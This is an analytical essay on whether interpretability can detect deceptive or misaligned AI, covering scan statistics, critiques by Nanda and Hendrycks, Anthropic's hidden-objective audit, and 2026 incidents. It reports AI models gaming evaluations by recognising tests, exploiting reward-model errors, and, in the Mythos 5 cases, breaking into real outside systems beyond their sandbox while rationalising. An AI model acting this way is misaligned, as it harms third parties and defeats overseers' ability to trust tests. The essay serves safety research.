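Activations are probably harder to fake than words, because a model can leave a plan out of its written reasoning but still needs some internal computation to carry it out. Training could move that computation into a form that interpretability tools don't read, however, so Amodei's caution makes sense for those tools too.

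### What a clean scan is worth

Made-up numbers show the difference between the two uses. Suppose 10% of candidate models have a serious flaw, and a scan catches 90% of the flawed ones but wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, 100 are flawed, and the scan flags 90 of them and passes 10. It also flags 45 of the 900 sound models and passes 855. So 865 models pass, and 10 of those are flawed. A clean scan therefore lowers the chance of a flaw from 10% to about 1.2%.

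Suppose the developers discard the 135 flagged models and train replacements independently, repeating this until every model passes. Each model that passes still has a 1.2% chance of being flawed, however many they discarded. Starting over in this way is the mulligan of 2019. If they instead train the flagged models further until they pass the scan, the chance depends on what the extra training does to the 90 flawed ones.

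| What happens to flagged models (illustrative) | Flawed share of models that pass |
|---|---|
| Developers discard them and draw new ones independently | 1.2% |
| Extra training removes every flaw | 1.0% |
| Extra training removes half the flaws and hides half | 5.5% |
| Extra training hides every flaw | 10% |

Extra training can do slightly better than discarding models, if it removes the flaws. At worst, it leaves the developers no better off than before they had a scan, but more confident. The scan can't distinguish these cases, because all the models now pass.

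Discarding a flagged model works as calculated only if each new model is an independent draw, but two models trained on the same data by the same method would probably share many flaws, including the ones the scan misses. Large training runs are also expensive, so developers have a strong reason to repair a flagged model instead of discarding it.

The 90% figure also doesn't show which flawed models the scan misses. Suppose that 10 of the 100 flawed models are deceptive, and that the scan misses exactly those 10. It still catches 90% of flawed models, which most people would count as "most problems". But 1% of candidates were deceptive before the scan, and about 1.2% of those that pass it are deceptive. The scan has removed many other models and none of the deceptive ones, so a clean result makes deception slightly more likely.

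Amodei doesn't say whether "most" means most kinds of problem, most cases, or most of the danger. There are reasons to fear that the problems a scan misses would tend to be the most dangerous ones. Hubinger cautioned in 2019 that the mulligan works only while the model isn't trying to deceive the tools. Developers also need known examples to measure how often a scan works, and most of the deceptive models available to them are ones they made themselves. A success rate on those may not carry over to a model that became deceptive on its own.

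### Would other methods do as well?

An older objection is that interpretability is poorly suited to most of these uses. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Segerie (2023) went through a long list of arguments for how the research might reduce risk and disagreed with most of them. He argued that people can probably do whatever they want to do with interpretability better without it, and he thought this was especially true of countering deceptive alignment.

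Amodei's comparison with questioning terrorists is a partial answer to Segerie's challenge, since the alternatives to interpretability mostly rely on behaviour, which a deceptive model controls. But developers can do more than question a model. They can also build honeypots, situations that tempt it to misbehave when it seems safe to do so, although these only work until the model recognises them. The best way to settle the challenge is therefore an experiment that gives some investigators interpretability tools and others only the alternatives.

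Neel Nanda, who leads a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, writes in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that he doesn't expect current lines of research to produce highly reliable ways to evaluate or monitor superintelligent systems, "with interpretability or otherwise". He thinks people came to see interpretability as the one right approach partly because they held black-box methods, which use only a model's outputs, to a standard that interpretability doesn't meet either. He recommends combining honeypots, extra training to make a model more forthcoming, and interpretability tools so that they support one another.

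Nanda contradicts Amodei less than his title suggests. He still wants people to invest in interpretability, and Amodei says in another footnote that it isn't the only way to reduce risk. They disagree mainly about the MRI Amodei envisions for the 2030s. Anthropic could meet its 2027 goal, which covers most problems in the models of that time, even if Nanda is right about superintelligence.

A portfolio of checks helps more when its parts fail on different models. If behavioural tests and a scan each miss 10% of flaws independently, together they miss only 1%, but if they miss the same 10%, the scan adds nothing. Deceptive models are the most likely to pass behavioural tests, so a scan that caught even a modest share of them would be more useful than one that caught nearly all the ordinary flaws those tests already find.

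Nanda has since acted on this view. He told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations to detect one chosen property. In December 2025 he described in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* how his team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering for work that it could test on current models and connect to specific safety goals.

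Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) replied to Amodei within weeks in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, published in AI Frontiers, and went further than Nanda. They argued that years of effort had failed to give insight into how AI behaves, and blamed the field's foundational assumption that people can explain a very complex system by reducing it to small mechanisms. They also pointed out that Google DeepMind had deprioritised sparse autoencoders the month before Amodei's essay appeared.

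Hendrycks and Hiscott's claim of no insight at all is too strong, because the Dallas circuit explains how a model reaches a particular answer. But tracing a few circuits is far from being able to check a model for deception. The 2026 findings on neurons suggest that the parts of a model are easier to read than they seemed when Hendrycks and Hiscott wrote. Their main complaint, though, is about what the parts do together, and there is much less evidence on that.

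### What Amodei has said since

Amodei's policy requests have grown considerably since 2025. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he explained that Anthropic had supported transparency rules while the risks were still unclear, and that it was now time for binding regulation. He proposed requiring third parties to test the largest models for four dangers, including loss of control, and letting the government block models that fail. He did not specify how testers should assess these dangers, so the proposal doesn't depend on a working interpretability "brain scan".

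In 2025 Amodei doubted that companies could slow down without truly compelling evidence of danger, and he thought interpretability was the most likely source of a "smoking gun". He later changed his mind, but not because of interpretability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems without being asked to, which was alarming even without knowing what the agents were thinking.

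In September 2026 Amodei again wanted "a year or two" of extra time, but he described its purpose more broadly, as a chance to "advance alignment". In 2025 he had wanted to use the lead to put interpretability on a firmer footing, along with other ways of reducing risk.

Looking inside models is still part of his argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) writes that whether developers lose control of a model depends partly on "how well we can look inside it to see what it is actually doing". He lists this alongside careful training and the willingness to hold a model back when something looks wrong.

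*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), a CNN report, describes the essay as announcing a pause in the general release of new advanced models. In the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says that Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

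The delay gains little time by the standard of the 2025 essay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days because research continues during the delay, though this is probably a slight underestimate. Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successors. Using his model, Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than any American lead over China would allow, and so would probably need an international agreement.

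## Interpretability in Anthropic's audits and investigations, 2025-2026

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, describes the experiment that Amodei cited in his 2025 essay, in which teams searched a model for a planted flaw. The experiment was Clarity's auditing game played on a language model.

### Four teams and a planted objective

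Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second network that scores answers in place of a human judge. Reward models make mistakes, and Marks and colleagues gave a language model the hidden objective of exploiting those mistakes. They first trained it on invented documents about errors that reward models supposedly make, such as scoring recipes higher when they contain chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit some of those errors. It also exploited others it had only read about, so it seems to have learned a general aim and not just a set of habits.

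Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had acquired that objective. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective, one in about 90 minutes. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and didn't find the objective.

The experiment doesn't settle Segerie's challenge, because it is hard to tell how much interpretability contributed to this success. The winning teams used sparse autoencoders, but they also used behavioural tricks and searched the training data. The losing team had neither the data nor the weights, so its failure doesn't show which of them mattered. The data was also unusually helpful, because Marks and colleagues had planted the objective by writing documents about it.

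A planted flaw is useful because someone knows the right answer and can check the auditors' work. But an objective that arises by itself in training may leave no documents that describe it. Real auditors also can't assume there is something to find, as players of an auditing game can. They therefore need to know how often their methods raise a false alarm on a sound model, which a game with one flawed model doesn't measure.

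### Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises its tests

Six months later, Anthropic used interpretability in its pre-release audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) uses the case as its leading example of interpretability that works. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising when it was being tested, and when it did, it chose the most ethical action in order to pass.

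Lindsey's team responded with a steering vector. Researchers typically make one for a concept by averaging a model's activations on texts where the concept is present and subtracting the average on texts where it is absent. Subtracting this vector from the model's activations weakens the model's representation of the concept. When the team subtracted a vector for "this is an evaluation", the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to roughly 8%.

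The 8% rate gave Anthropic a good reason not to trust the 0%, and more tests of the same kind could not have provided that reason. But the 8% is not an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in ordinary use. Subtracting the vector only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, so a better vector might have raised the rate further. The subtraction may also have disturbed something else in the model, since steering vectors can have unintended effects, as Hewitt's experiments showed.

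This is a more modest use of interpretability than Amodei's brain scan. The researchers still measured the model's behaviour with tests, and used interpretability to repair those tests. It worked because they already knew which concept to look for. The technique was simple, and Nanda stressed in his talk on his team's change of direction that it had proved more effective here than more complex methods.

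### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic also has to argue that its models are safe enough as a whole. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) contends that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely. The term refers to a serious, undiscovered flaw that affects the model's behaviour in general rather than only in certain situations.

The argument has four parts. Earlier Claude models haven't turned out to have such a flaw. Experience with training processes that researchers designed adversarially suggests the flaw is somewhat unlikely to arise. The training that produced the current models is somewhat unlikely to have caused it. The alignment assessment of the current models makes it unlikely that they have it now.

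Interpretability is not one of the four parts of the case for this claim, but it fits naturally into one of them, the alignment assessment, alongside behavioural tests, as in the audit of Sonnet 4.5. The assessment takes up about half of the roughly twelve pages on this claim, so it is important, but the other three parts rest mainly on how Anthropic trains its models and what happened with earlier ones. The four parts are not independent, because a new kind of flaw that tests don't easily detect might undermine several of them at once.

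Anthropic says one limitation of its case is that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes. It also says that some forms of context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's guide to the report for security specialists, notes that Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

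METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an outside review in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their work relatively lightweight and base it only on the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. A review based only on the report can test whether the argument is coherent, but it can't confirm the underlying measurements, including any readings of the models' internals.

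### Explaining the 2026 incidents

By then, several Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises, which gave Anthropic a more direct test of its audits. Anthropic wanted to know why the models had done this, and published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which covers four such cases.

Anthropic found all four cases by searching transcripts, not by looking inside a model. It found three with an AI-assisted search of about 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth when it scanned further transcripts it was assembling for METR. A later search of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

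The most worrying case involves Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Its task was to break into a fictional company's network. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access. It published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's live database. In its written reasoning, it kept describing the internet as simulated.

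In July Anthropic took that reasoning largely at face value and called the incidents closer to operational failures. It now says it shouldn't have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". The new assessment identifies two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing the task even when this could do harm. This diagnosis draws on the main experiments on Mythos 5.

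| Question | What Anthropic did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Could the model recognise signs of the real internet? | Showed each piece of evidence to a fresh copy, out of context | The copies judged 79% of it to be real; during the incident the model did so about 1% of the time |
| Did such signs change what it did? | Reran a key decision with stronger evidence that the target was real | It said the target might be real 88% of the time, up from 11%, but acted outside its sandbox about as often as before, around 45% |
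| Were its answers to questions candid? | Described a question as a private note that operators wouldn't read | It acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time, up from 13% |
| Did its written reasoning match its internal state? | Read its activations with two interpretability tools | Weak signs of unstated doubt |

Only the last row uses interpretability. The diagnosis of bias and recklessness does not depend on it, and neither does Anthropic's best evidence about what kept the model going. To get that evidence, Anthropic inserted a reminder of the task's limits at different points. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the latest thing it had read, 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since, and never when there was no reminder. Anthropic suspects that a model's own recent activity gives it a kind of momentum.

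The internal evidence addresses a narrower question, whether Mythos 5 had doubts that it didn't write down. One tool, the template lens, compares an activation with the average activation that comes before a given word in ordinary text. Where the model called its surroundings simulated, 11.6% of positions had activations resembling those before words such as "probably" and "perhaps", compared with 8.2% in matched text. The other tool, a natural language autoencoder, describes an activation in a paragraph of English. These descriptions contained some version of "this is real" for 44 (19%) of the 234 actions in which the model referred to a simulation.

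A natural language autoencoder sometimes produces made-up descriptions, so the 19% is little evidence of doubts unless the tool would produce such descriptions less often for a model without doubts. The descriptions of the model's answers to later questions are also ambiguous. For 4% of the answers that denied any harm, the tool repeatedly produced descriptions like "building a justification for continuing". These may reveal a motive, but they are also a fair summary of the text the model was writing. Anthropic calls the internal results inconclusive on their own.

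A second case gives slightly more reason to take the tools' finding about Mythos 5 seriously, because it shows that they don't detect hidden doubts in every transcript. An internal research model had also broken into real systems, after persuading itself that it was in a replica of the internet. The tools showed a consistent sign of rationalisation at one point in its reasoning, where it kept looking for reasons to continue after establishing that its internet access was real. They showed no sign of hidden doubts elsewhere in its reasoning.

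Anthropic says it trusts a model's written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That is understandable, but these methods depend on the model reporting its motives honestly, which was the point in dispute. Evidence from the model's internals would be most valuable in such a dispute, but so far it is too weak to settle one.

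A separate incident allows a rough comparison with investigators who worked from behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access in a similar exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, an investigation for AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replicated the exercise in simulation, studied the model's behaviour and written reasoning, and asked it questions.

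AISI's team found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Results were similar for models from other companies. These findings, which the team reached without relying on the model's internals, largely agree with what Anthropic found in its own four cases.

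Anthropic says that its pre-release auditing did not reveal misalignment this severe. The company had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its limits. Tools that read activations don't close that gap, because a model has activations only while it is processing a particular input. They can't detect the behaviour before release unless someone runs an exercise that brings it out. Enumerative safety was meant to avoid this problem by checking the features that all inputs share, but neither tool in the investigation does this.

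Anthropic also looked for the origin of the bias in its models and training data going back to the Claude 4 series, but found no definite root cause. Biased reasoning had become less common in newer models. Adding more alignment exercises to training reduced it further, so such exercises may partly explain the earlier decline. METR is investigating all four incidents with much wider access than it had for the Risk Report, including access to transcripts and to employees who are allowed to share confidential information.

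### Anthropic changes its priorities

Investigations like these are one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has turned away from its long-standing aim of understanding models completely. In his update of 3 December, Lindsey writes that over the past year the team has come to prioritise research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now concentrates on detecting misalignment that models don't put into words and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. It also studies more basic questions about how models think and generalise from their training.

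Lindsey explains that when a model attacks a real system or tries to cover up something it wasn't allowed to do, people want to know what it was "thinking" and what drove the decision, which are natural questions for interpretability. Interpretability is also needed because written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

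This second reason seems the stronger one. In the 2026 incidents, investigators could learn most of what they needed from long written transcripts. If future models do more of their thinking without writing it down, investigators would have much less evidence, and tools that now supply weak supporting evidence might become the main source. The monitoring results also support this reason. In Anthropic's retrospective tests, new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, although Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour.

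Lindsey wants interpretability to help catch misalignment during training as well as after release. That could conflict with Amodei's rule about the test set if developers keep changing the training in response to what interpretability reveals.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, one of the team's newer tools, is suited to reading steps that a model doesn't write down. Anthropic introduced it in its 2026 "workspace" paper as a way to read out the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers.

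A Jacobian is a table whose entry in row *i* and column *j* shows how much output *i* changes when input *j* changes by a tiny amount. For the lens, the inputs are the activations at one layer, and the outputs are values computed later, on the way to the model's choice of words. Researchers compute the table at many positions in text and average the results to get one fixed table for each layer. Multiplying a new activation by its layer's table gives a readout of the words the activation tends to push the model towards. When the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a good readout from a middle layer would include "Texas", even if the model writes only "Austin".

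The Jacobian lens is a better guide than the template lens to the steps a model is using, because it is based on an activation's effect on later computation rather than on resemblance. Its weakness is that it averages these effects across positions, so one noisy measurement can distort the result. For example, if an activation's measured effects on "Texas" at three positions are 0.5, 0.3 and -2.0, and the last is mostly noise, the average is -0.4 and the lens would wrongly show the activation suppressing the word. Without the noisy position, the average is 0.4.

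Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version called the J++ lens. It sorts a layer's activations into clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each cluster and combines them with learned weights. The weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts. In their tests, the new lens revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original. The result is still a single table for each layer, so it can't capture effects that depend heavily on context. It also reads out tokens, so it is poorly suited to concepts that no word or part of a word expresses.

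### Should anyone still try to understand the whole model?

Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year before Lindsey's update, and was blunter about its disappointments. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping they would give a readable account of any activation. Nanda and colleagues now think they made significant tactical errors. For months they improved the trade-off between sparsity and accurate reconstruction without learning whether the autoencoders were useful. A perfect reconstruction would have been very useful, but nobody knew how much a somewhat smaller error would help.

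The team learned more when it tested the autoencoders on practical tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built on readable features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but it mostly didn't. Results were also poor on unlearning, the attempt to remove particular knowledge from a model. The team therefore recommends choosing a proxy task with a measurable result, where success would convince researchers that they were closer to the goal. The repair of Sonnet 4.5's tests is the kind of success the team has in mind.

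Near-complete understanding of models still looks far off to Nanda and colleagues, and the useful results so far have come from very incomplete understanding. But they don't think ambitious reverse engineering is useless or should stop, and they can't rule out that it would succeed with more time.

One commenter on the post objected that important discoveries rarely start with a plan for their impact. The commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and might have done worse had they considered only work likely to pay off within ten years. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. The appeal to Newton and Darwin is also selective, since people remember the open-ended projects that succeeded and forget the rest. Someone who expects very powerful AI within a few years also has a reason to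 be impatient that Newton did not have.

A better argument for the ambitious project is its original purpose. As testingthewaters points out in a discussion of the recent neuron findings, Elhage and others hoped in 2021 that reverse engineering would help people explain current safety problems and anticipate those of future models. Researchers can build a proxy task only for a problem they have already thought of. Steering helped with Sonnet 4.5 because Lindsey's team knew to look for awareness of tests, and the Mythos 5 investigators had a transcript of the incident to apply their tools to. Neither method would help much with a danger that nobody has imagined or seen.

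Nobody has shown that full reverse engineering would do better, but people are still working on it. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online survey of AI safety research, estimates that the field has the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers and lists Olah among them.
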